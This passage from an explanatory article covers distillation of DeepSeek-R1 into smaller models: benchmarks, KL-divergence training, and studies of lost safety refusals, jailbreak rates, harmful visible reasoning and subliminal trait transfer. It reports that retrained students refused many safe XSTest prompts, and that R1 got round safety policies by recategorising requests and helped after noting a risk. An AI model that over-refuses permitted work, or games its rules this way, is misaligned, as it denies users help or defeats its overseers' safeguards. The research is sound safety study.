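| OpenAI o1-mini | – | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1,820 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

These results date from early 2025, when o1-mini was one of the few reasoning models anyone could use, and then only through OpenAI's own service. The 32B student beat it on every test except Codeforces, scoring 72.6 percent on AIME against o1-mini's 63.6 percent. By May, Alibaba had published a 4-billion-parameter model that scored higher still, at 73.8 percent.

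The 1.5B student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, a far larger general-purpose model, but it was weaker outside mathematics. It did worse than GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, and its 33.8 percent on GPQA is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions. It also started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, so distillation doesn't account for all of its AIME score.

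The smaller students could solve many more problems than they solved reliably. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the 7B student's score on AIME rose from 55.5 to 83.3 percent, and the 70B student's rose to 86.7 percent, the same as R1's with voting. Making 64 attempts takes 64 times as much computing as making one, which partly defeats the purpose of using a small model.

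The performance lost by starting from smaller models can be estimated roughly by comparing the students with R1 right after step 3, when it had been through the same fine-tuning. DeepSeek's tests at that stage gave R1 78.1 percent on AIME and 71.2 percent on GPQA. The 32B student scored 5.5 points lower on AIME and 9.1 points lower on GPQA. The larger gap on GPQA makes sense, since science questions depend more on knowledge, and 800,000 samples can't supply everything a model twenty times larger has learned.

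### A newer exam and broader tests

The AIME 2024 problems were public before DeepSeek trained the students. DeepSeek took its mathematics training problems from competitions before 2023 and removed text that overlapped with the tests, but it could not control what Alibaba and Meta had trained the starting models on. AIME 2025 avoids this problem because it took place after the students' release. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for five of the six students on AIME 2025 and on two tests of more ordinary chatbot work. In Arena-Hard, a judge model rates replies to difficult user requests, and IFEval checks whether a reply follows instructions about its form.

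| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 92.3 | 83.3 |
| 70B student | 70.0 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 79.3 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 72.5 |
| 14B student | 69.7 | 44.5 | 48.0 | 72.6 |
| 8B student | 50.4 | 27.8 | 17.6 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 22.8 | 4.5 | 39.9 |

R1 scored about 10 points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored about 5 points lower, so the 2025 exam was probably somewhat harder for models. The students with 8 to 70 billion parameters dropped 14 to 25 points. The 32B student also fell behind the 70B one, which it had narrowly beaten on the 2024 exam.

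Leaked problems in the starting models might explain part of the drop. But the 8B student, which started from Llama, lost almost as much as the 14B and 32B students, which started from Qwen, so Alibaba's training data can't fully explain it. Imitation may work less well on less familiar problems. The test setup could also matter. The Qwen team's AIME 2024 scores for the students are identical to DeepSeek's, so the team may have copied those and run only the newer exam itself. Whatever the cause, 72.6 percent overstated the 32B student's ability.

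On Arena-Hard, the 32B student trailed R1 by more than 31 points, probably in large part because it lacked the final step of R1's training. The reinforcement learning in that step, step 4, raised R1's own score from 75.6 to 92.3. The 32B student was therefore a much weaker substitute for R1 as a general chatbot than for mathematics.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

In a supplement to its paper, DeepSeek tested whether a small model could learn to reason equally well without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the starting model of its 32B student, with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. In each step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems. Over more than 10,000 steps, it wrote at least 5 million solutions, compared with the 800,000 samples in the distillation set.

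| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The reinforcement learning brought the model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, but distillation did better on every test. Since both models started from the same base, this is good evidence that a developer who already has a strong teacher model should distill from it.

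Before distilling R1 into smaller models, DeepSeek spent about 147,000 GPU hours on R1's reasoning training and on creating the samples used to train those models, in addition to the computation needed to train the base model. R1 itself had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek expects that progress beyond existing models will still need larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

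The comparison also leaves out the option of combining the two methods. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, from spring 2025, came closer to that. The Qwen team fine-tuned it on solutions from an earlier reasoning model and then applied reinforcement learning. It scored 81.4 percent on AIME 2024 and 72.9 percent on AIME 2025, well above DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. Its base model was also newer, so the training method doesn't account for the whole difference.

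Reinforcement learning had mixed results on still smaller models. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their replies grew longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own Instruct version. The distilled 7B model scored 55.5 percent, though it was built on a newer starting model. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a small model if the starting model is suitable, but in these tests it helped less than distillation.

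### A better teacher in May 2025

DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1, on 28 May 2025, according to NVIDIA (2025). DeepSeek reports that the update raised R1's score from 79.8 to 91.4 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam and from 70.0 to 87.5 percent on AIME 2025. The company used the new model's reasoning to train one more student, this time from Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model Alibaba had published that spring.

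| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's student of R1-0528 | 86.0 | 76.3 | 61.1 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 67.3 | 62.0 |

By these figures, DeepSeek's new student outperformed January's 32B student in mathematics with a quarter of the parameters. DeepSeek also pointed out, in a description that appears in LM Studio's *deepseek r1 0528 qwen3 8b* (2025), that the student matched Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter flagship on AIME 2024. That comparison covers a single exam of 30 problems. On GPQA's science questions, the student scored slightly below even Qwen3-8B.

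Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured the distilled model at 65 percent on AIME (presumably the 2024 exam) and 63.7 percent on AIME 2025, which is 21 and about 13 points below the scores DeepSeek reported. Settings such as how much text a model may write before answering can change reasoning models' results considerably. Without a score for Qwen3-8B under the same conditions, it is hard to know how much of the distilled model's lead over it would remain.

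Qwen3-8B is a useful comparison because it is also distilled. Alibaba made it from the same base model as DeepSeek's student, but used a different method and its own larger models as teachers. DeepSeek's model had a stronger teacher, which may be why it did better at mathematics.

### Learning from probabilities

DeepSeek trained its student models only on text, whereas Hinton and colleagues had used their teacher model's probabilities in 2015. A language model produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary at every position in a text.

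Matching probabilities is simplest when teacher and student divide text into the same tokens. All Qwen3 models share a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. DeepSeek's models have a different vocabulary from Qwen and Llama, which is probably one reason the company trained its distilled models on the text of R1's reasoning.

To train a student this way, a developer needs a measure of how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly. It has two versions. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, then

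forward KL = Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

reverse KL = Σ q × log(q ÷ p)

with the sum running over all tokens in the vocabulary. Forward KL weights each disagreement by how likely the teacher is to write the token, and reverse KL by how likely the student is to write it.

A vocabulary of just "yes" and "no" is enough to see the difference:

| Situation | Teacher (yes / no) | Student (yes / no) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
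|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student neglects a good answer | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| The student often gives a bad answer | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

For example, the forward KL in the top row is 0.50 × log(0.50 ÷ 0.99) + 0.50 × log(0.50 ÷ 0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614. The large term comes from "no", which has a probability of 0.50 under the teacher but only 0.01 under the student. Reverse KL gives this mismatch little weight because it weights each answer by the student's probability. In the bottom row, the student gives "no" a probability of 0.50 although the teacher gives it almost none, and reverse KL penalizes that much more heavily.

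The choice between forward and reverse KL matters because a small student often can't copy the teacher perfectly. If it could, both would reach zero. Suppose the student can't tell the two situations apart and has to use the same probabilities in both. Average forward KL is then lowest when the student uses the mean of the teacher's probabilities, so it would write "no" 25.5 percent of the time. Average reverse KL is lowest at 9.1 percent. The student trained with reverse KL makes fewer bad mistakes, but it also gives less variety where both answers are fine.

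Training a student on text sampled from its teacher's probabilities amounts to minimizing forward KL, because the average cross-entropy loss equals the forward KL plus a constant that the student can't change. DeepSeek kept only correct solutions, so its students learned to match a filtered version of the teacher.

### Qwen3's strong-to-weak distillation

Qwen3 consists of eight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Alibaba put the two largest, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, through four stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the other six, it used a shorter process that the *Qwen3 Technical Report* calls strong-to-weak distillation. Each of these six started as a base model of the same size that Alibaba had already trained on trillions of tokens.

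The process has two phases. The first is off-policy, meaning that the students train on text they did not generate. The larger models generated replies, some with a long chain of reasoning and some without, and training on these taught the students basic reasoning and how to switch between the two kinds of reply.

The on-policy phase works the other way round:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes its own reply.
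2. A teacher, either Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship, processes that reply and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the KL divergence between its probabilities and the teacher's.

The on-policy phase is meant to correct the mistakes the student actually makes. Text written by a strong teacher contains few of these mistakes. If a student trained on such text makes an error in the third line of a calculation, it has to continue from text unlike most of its training data. In the on-policy phase, the training text includes such errors, and the teacher's probabilities show how to continue after them. These probabilities also give feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for a whole solution.

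The Qwen team does not specify which version of KL it used. Reverse KL suits on-policy training because it needs samples from the student, and the student's own outputs provide them. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) uses both forward and reverse KL. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was first trained on 20,000 solutions from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, with a loss that combined forward KL and cross-entropy. It then generated four replies to each of 50,000 prompts and was trained on those with reverse KL alone.

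To measure how much the on-policy phase helped, the Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had completed the off-policy phase and trained it further in two ways, using only mathematics and programming prompts. The figures in brackets are the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training of the 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
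|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning on all four tests, with a tenth of the GPU hours. This comparison is fairer than DeepSeek's because the model trained with reinforcement learning had already learned from a teacher. As with R1, the GPU hours don't include training the teacher. That matters less to a company like Alibaba, which needs the large models anyway and can spread their cost over six students.

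The Qwen team also concludes that on-policy distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning only made it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The evidence is thin, because an AIME exam has 30 problems and the gains from 90.0 to 93.3 percent and from 83.3 to 86.7 percent each amount to one more problem solved.

The finished Qwen3 models did much better than DeepSeek's January students. Qwen3-4B scored 65.6 percent on AIME 2025, against 49.6 percent for the 32B student, and 76.6 on Arena-Hard, against 60.8, but it trailed on GPQA, with 55.9 percent against 62.1. These scores can't show how much of the improvement came from the distillation method, because the Qwen3 models also had newer base models and different teachers.

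### DeepSeek-V4 uses distillation to merge models

DeepSeek also adopted on-policy distillation, but for a different purpose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. DeepSeek had finished R1's training with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, it replaced that kind of stage entirely with on-policy distillation.

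DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, programming, following instructions and working as an agent. Each specialist went through fine-tuning on examples from its area and then reinforcement learning with rewards designed for it. More than ten of them then served as teachers for a single student. The loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences:

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialist i)

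The weight wᵢ reflects how important each specialist is. The student generates its own replies, and the specialist for the task supplies the probabilities, so the mathematics specialist supplies them for mathematics problems and the programming specialist for code. According to DeepSeek, this largely avoids the performance loss that often occurs when developers average the parameters of several models or train one model on many kinds of reward at once.

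Earlier work often saved computation by comparing probabilities only for the token the student had written, instead of for the whole vocabulary. In the "yes" and "no" example, if the teacher's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 and the student's are both 0.50, the estimate is −0.68 when the student writes "yes" and 3.91 when it writes "no". The average is the correct 1.61, but each estimate is far from it. DeepSeek found that such noise often made training unstable, so it computes the full sum at every position.

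With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, storing one teacher's scores for a text of a million tokens would take at least 200 GB at 16 bits per score. DeepSeek therefore stores only the teacher's last internal state for each token, which is much smaller, and recalculates the probabilities from it during the student's training. It also sorts the training samples by teacher, so that it has to keep the part of the network that does this calculation in memory for only one teacher at a time.

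None of this makes V4-Pro smaller, so it is not a distilled variant in the way the R1 students are. V4-Flash is smaller, but it isn't one either, because DeepSeek trained it from scratch on 32 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the 33 trillion it used for V4-Pro. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, four times as many as the largest R1 student, although DeepSeek stores most of its weights at 4 bits.

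The two models differ most in factual knowledge. Before post-training, V4-Flash correctly answered 30.1 percent of the questions on a test of short factual answers, compared with 55.2 percent for V4-Pro. Their scores in school mathematics were close, at 90.8 and 92.6 percent. DeepSeek reports that after post-training, V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks if it is allowed to generate more text before answering, but remains behind on knowledge and on the most complex agent tasks.

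## 2025 to 2026: whether distilled models kept their parents' refusals

In most English-language tests, the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 give harmful replies more often than R1 does, and much more often than Instruct models of the same size. Only the 70-billion-parameter model started from a model that, like R1, already had safety training (Llama 3.3 70B Instruct), so it is the clearest test of what distillation removed.

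### DeepSeek's safety report covers R1 but not the students

A supplement to the R1 paper gives safety results for R1 and for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, but none for the models distilled from R1. In the main test, DeepSeek asked each model 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. GPT-4o sorted the replies into safe, unsafe and refused. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreak instructions attached to the questions.

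| Model | Unsafe replies | Refusals | Unsafe replies to jailbreaks | Refusals of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

DeepSeek rates the downloadable R1 as moderately safe, comparable to GPT-4o. It bases this on a version of the test in 50 languages, where R1 scored 74.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o 75.2. In the table, the two models are comparable on direct questions, but R1 gave almost three times as many unsafe replies to jailbreaks as GPT-4o. The filter, which runs only on DeepSeek's own service, checks conversations for keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review. GPT-4o's figures include the effect of whatever filters OpenAI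 uses, so comparing them with the figures for R1 without its filter is not quite fair.

R1 did worse on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Without the filter, only 35.0 percent of its replies were safe, compared with 72.7 percent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek attributes this to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. An outside study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), reports that R1 gave harmful replies to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, along with some evidence that it is much less safe than V3. A student that copied R1 perfectly would therefore answer most direct questions safely but give unsafe replies to most jailbreaks.

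### The 70B student and both its parents

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the 70B distilled model alongside Llama 3.3 and R1. They used one broad set of requests that violate government or company policies, and three sets about cybersecurity. The figures are safety rates, the share of replies that GPT-4o judged harmless, whether or not the model refused outright.

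| Test | Prompts | Llama 3.3 70B (starting model) | 70B student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations | 5,694 | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 500 | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Targeted phishing | 200 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student scored below its starting model on all four tests. The 7-point drop on policy violations is too large to be chance with so many prompts, but the drop on phishing amounts to only eight conversations. The comparison with its teacher, R1, was mixed because R1 was much more willing to help with cyberattacks. None of the three models came close to OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 70.1 percent on policy violations and at least 80 percent on the other three tests.

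The loss also varied by category in the policy test. The student was more than 20 points less safe than Llama 3.3 in some categories, including security risks, but 11 points safer on hate speech. When it did help with phishing, it was slightly more skilful, averaging 1.96 on a 0-to-5 scale for persuasion, rapport and argument, compared with 1.61 for Llama 3.3 and 2.89 for R1.

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same student with its starting model, Llama 3.3 Instruct, using GPT-4o to judge pairs of replies to the same request. In 350 selected pairs, GPT-4o preferred Llama 3.3's reply on safety grounds 45.7 percent of the time and the student's 32.3 percent. The student did better in 76.6 percent of cases when compared with Llama 3.1 70B, the base model from which Meta made Llama 3.3 Instruct. Distillation evidently weakened Meta's safety training but didn't undo all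 of it.

A test in Chinese gave a different result. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues of the telecoms company China Unicom asked models risky questions about discrimination and about content that violates Chinese guidelines on values. The 70B student refused 55.1 percent of them and Llama 3.3 refused 52.5 percent. The student gave harmful replies to 3.5 percent and Llama to 6.9 percent, which correspond to 16 and 32 replies in a set of 463 questions. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese text and that DeepSeek's training data, much of it Chinese, made up for this. The improvement did not extend to discrimination, where the student refused 19.8 percent of questions and Llama 25.9 percent.

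### The five students without a safety-trained starting model

For the other students, R1 is the only parent with substantial safety training. Jiang and colleagues tested all six students and R1 on about 310 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongReject. They scored both the reasoning and the answers with Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful text. R1's safety rate was 84.7 percent, while the students' rates ranged from 19.2 percent for the smallest to 55.3 percent for the 70B model. The difference was much smaller on 250 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, where R1 scored 62.8 percent, five of the students scored between 49 and 57 percent, and the 70B student scored 67.2 percent.

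These figures count one reply per request, but a user can ask again. Jiang and colleagues sampled five replies to each of 60 requests from StrongReject. The 32B student's replies were safe 58.7 percent of the time, but all five replies were safe for only 31.7 percent of the requests. The corresponding figures for R1 were 93.7 and 78.3 percent.

Many users would have chosen between a distilled model and an ordinary chat model that runs on the same machine. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared five distilled models with the Instruct models of the same family and size. None of the five was trained from these Instruct models, but the comparison shows what a user gave up by switching to the distilled model.

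| Size | Instruct, plain requests | Student, plain requests | Instruct, jailbreaks | Student, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 92.3% | 18.2% | 60.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 95.5% | 36.1% | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 8B | 99.0% | 59.1% | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 99.0% | 68.4% | 66.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 99.4% | 74.1% | 69.6% | 58.4% |

The students were less safe than the Instruct models mainly on harmful requests made without a jailbreak, which the students often answered and the Instruct models almost always handled safely. Jailbreaks worked on both kinds of model.

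The 32B student's safety rate on plain requests is 74.1 percent here but 50.5 percent in Jiang and colleagues' test, although both studies used StrongReject and Llama Guard. One possible reason for the difference is that the judge in one study was given only the final answers.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues also compared all six students with Instruct models, which they treat as the students' base models, though this is correct only for the 70B student. On average, the students refused 59.4 percent of the risky Chinese questions and the Instruct models 60.7 percent. The students gave fewer harmful replies (3.1 percent compared with 5.6 percent), but also fewer replies that guided the user responsibly (50.7 percent compared with 55.6 percent). Their accuracy was 2 points lower on multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content. These differences are small compared with the English ones.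 The Chinese test covers discrimination and values, while StrongReject consists of requests for help with wrongdoing, so the students may simply be weaker on the second kind of question.

Even the effect of size depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues found that safety rates on harmful requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, rose from 52.7 percent for students with 1.5 billion parameters to 80.0 percent for those with 32 billion. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) counted refusals on another selection from WildChat and found that they fell with size, from 78.2 to 49.6 percent. Both results can be true if larger students more often answer dubious requests harmlessly instead of declining them, though the choice of prompts and judge may also contribute.

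### What the training left out

One explanation is that the distilled models' training data contained few refusals. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that DeepSeek documents no safety training for these models. R1 received safety training after the fine-tuning it shares with them. Its much higher score on StrongReject fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because R1 is also about ten times the size of the largest distilled model.

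Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing safety training. Zhou and colleagues suspect this happened to the 70B student, in line with earlier research on fine-tuned chat models. Among the other developers' reasoning models that Jiang and colleagues tested, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and NovaSky-AI's Sky-T1 both began from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. QwQ was safe on 97.1 percent of StrongReject requests and Sky-T1 on 51.4 percent. Sky-T1's score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's 32B student, which began from the base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Starting from a safety-trained model therefore gives no lasting protection if later training isn't designed to preserve refusals. QwQ's score also shows that a model can reason at length and still refuse harmful requests.

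The starting model probably still matters somewhat. Skywork-o1, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 66.1 percent, while DeepSeek's 8B student, built on the base version, scored 46.6 percent. The two were also trained on different data, so the starting model may not account for the whole gap.

### Refusals return when the model skips its reasoning

Jiang and colleagues made nearly all of the distilled models' replies safe by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, which forced the model to answer immediately. This suggests that the models had learned to refuse, because a change to the prompt should not make a model refuse reliably if it never learned to.

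| Student | Plain requests, normal | Plain requests, no reasoning | Jailbreaks, normal | Jailbreaks, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 48.8% | 92.8% |
| 7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 89.2% |
| 8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 48.8% | 96.8% |
| 14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 54.8% | 97.6% |
| 32B | 50.5% | 99.7% | 57.2% | 98.8% |
| 70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 67.2% | 98.8% |

Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because a reply without reasoning can't contain harmful reasoning. Jiang and colleagues judged reasoning and answers separately and found that, across R1 and all the students, 22.4 percent of replies to StrongReject combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. But another 36.5 percent had an unsafe answer, and unsafe answers also nearly disappear when the student skips its reasoning.

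The students can refuse, including the five that did not start from an Instruct model. They may have learned this from the general samples in DeepSeek's training set, some of which came from V3's own fine-tuning data. DeepSeek left the reasoning out of its samples for simple queries, so an empty reasoning section may lead a student to answer in the style of those samples. Switching off the reasoning is still a poor fix, since people choose these models for their reasoning.

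Longer reasoning also helped, but much less. When Jiang and colleagues forced the student models to continue reasoning, the 32B model's safety rate rose from 50.5 to 76.4 percent on plain requests but hardly changed on jailbreaks.

To study how reasoning leads to an answer, Yamaguchi and colleagues had four models each write five lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, then drew five answers from each line of reasoning. The answers agreed with one another much more often once the reasoning was fixed, which means the models had not fully decided whether to refuse before they began to reason.

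To find which sentence decided the outcome, they took 32 prompts on which the outcome depended almost entirely on the reasoning, and restarted the reasoning after each sentence. For DeepSeek's 8B student, it was often the first sentence. On a prompt asking for help with identity theft, the answers scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help) when the reasoning opened with the student "trying to figure out how someone might" do it, and 0.00 when it opened by noting that "someone is asking me how to" do it.

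The same openings had a similar effect on DeepSeek's 7B student, which began from a Qwen model instead of a Llama one. The two students share only their training data, so they probably learned the pattern from it. More than 90 percent of the text in DeepSeek's set is worked solutions to mathematics, programming and science problems, many of which open with the model trying to figure something out. The students may also comply because they open their reasoning about a crime in the same way, and so treat it as a problem to solve.

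### Harmful text in the visible reasoning

A reasoning model can decline a request after writing much of the harmful content in its reasoning, where anyone running the model can read it. In DeepSeek's HarmBench results, R1's safety rate was 58.0 percent for the answer alone and 35.0 percent for the full reply, including the reasoning.

Harmful reasoning alone doesn't explain the students' low scores. The judge that Yamaguchi and colleagues used was given only the final answers, and it still found that many complied. In Jiang and colleagues' pooled results, unsafe reasoning led to an unsafe answer about 61 percent of the time on StrongReject and 82 percent on jailbreaks. Safe reasoning rarely led to an unsafe answer on StrongReject, but it did about 12 percent of the time on jailbreaks. A filter that checks only the reasoning would therefore miss some harmful answers.

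### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on traits through text unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After another copy of the same model trained on those lists, it named the owl as its favorite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. A teacher that had learned to give malicious answers also passed on some of that tendency through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

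The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point. Number lists from a small GPT model did not pass the trait to a Qwen model, or the other way round. A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, and the matrix J describes how the outputs on the training text respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly JΔ. One training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and Δ is

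Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this. If the two models have unrelated weights, Δ is not small and the approximation fails.

DeepSeek trained R1 from its own base model and the students from Qwen and Llama models, so the condition for subliminal learning doesn't hold. Mathematics solutions written by R1 should not have passed on its refusals, or its willingness to help with cyberattacks, in this way. The students could still have copied the pattern in the opening sentences, because those sentences are in the text they were trained on. Subliminal learning is more plausible when a model is its own teacher, as in Google's quantization-aware training of Gemma 3, where it might even help preserve refusals.

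### Other distilled models

Not every distilled model had the same outcome as R1's students. Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba distilled from larger Qwen3 models, also skipped reinforcement learning, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it tended to refuse more than DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students. Their results show that a distilled model can refuse fairly often without a separate round of training with safety rewards. They did not test Qwen3-8B's teacher or base model, so they couldn't tell whether it kept all of its parents' refusals.

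*aiXamine* (2026) tested models distilled from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B by different methods. DeepSeek's students had markedly different safety profiles from the Cogito models, whose training emphasizes following instructions. The study also gave each model 50 deliberately altered prompts and compared its internal state at the end of each prompt with that of the original model. The Cogito models' states stayed close to the original's, while those of DeepSeek's students had almost nothing in common with it.

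That fits the idea that DeepSeek's training overwrote more of the starting model. But the prompts came from a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, so the measurement is only weak evidence about refusal. Also, at the end of the prompt, a reasoning model prepares to start thinking while an ordinary one prepares to answer, which could make their states differ even if both would refuse the same requests.

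### Repairing the students

Several groups retrained the students to refuse. Jiang and colleagues built a set of 40,000 examples by having the 70B student answer harmful and harmless prompts five times each and keeping the prompts for which all five replies were safe. Training on these examples raised the 7B student's safety rate on plain requests from 36.4 to 53.4 percent. Its average over six mathematics and programming tests also rose, from about 54 to 58 percent, because of gains in programming. Training instead on safe replies from GPT-3.5, which contain no reasoning, raised the safety rate to 95.2 percent but lowered the student's LiveCodeBench score from 39.3 to 14.5 percent.

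STAR-1 achieved most of the safety gain without that damage, using only 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues began with about 41,000 harmful requests. They gave R1 a written safety policy for each one and had it reason about the policy before answering. GPT-4o then scored every reply for safety, sound reasoning and use of the right rules. Only 2,368 replies received full marks on all three, and the team chose 1,000 of these to cover a wide range of topics. Training the 8B student on them took 45 minutes on eight workstation GPUs.

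| Student | Safety before | Safety after STAR-1 | Reasoning before | Reasoning after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Each figure is an average over four safety tests or five reasoning tests. All five repaired students were safer than the Instruct models of the same size. When Wang and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the examples and kept only the refusals, the 1.5B student's safety rate reached only 54.1 percent. For ordinary Instruct models, though, examples without reasoning worked better.

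The small number of examples needed suggests that the students already recognized most harmful requests but had to learn to refuse them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues saw the same in R1 itself. When asked how to hold a large event without the police finding out, R1 noted in its reasoning that the plan might be illegal, then gave the advice anyway. For *RealSafe-R1*, they told R1 to refuse whenever it noticed a clear risk and collected 15,000 of the resulting replies, 5,000 of them to jailbreaks. They had first tried giving R1 detailed policies, but it sometimes avoided them by assigning a request to a more lenient category.

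After training on these replies, the students no longer gave any measurable help with plain StrongReject requests. Jailbreaks still worked, but less well. With PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, the 32B student's compliance score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues report that reasoning did not suffer, and the average over their five general tests stayed level or rose. But one of the five tests measures truthfulness, which improved by 3 to 8 points at every size. Without that test, the average falls by about 1 to 2 points for four of the students and rises by 1 point for the 14B student. LiveCodeBench scores fell at all five sizes, by 0.6 to 3.6 points.

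Over-refusal was a much bigger problem. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look suspicious, such as questions about the private lives of fictional characters. The table shows the share each student refused completely.

| Student | Unsafe prompts, before | Unsafe prompts, after RealSafe-R1 | Safe prompts, before | Safe prompts, after RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.5% | 85.5% | 18.0% | 72.0% |
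| 7B | 35.5% | 98.0% | 8.4% | 88.8% |
| 8B | 24.5% | 87.0% | 6.8% | 35.6% |
| 14B | 24.5% | 87.0% | 4.8% | 23.6% |
| 32B | 26.5% | 81.0% | 4.8% | 18.8% |

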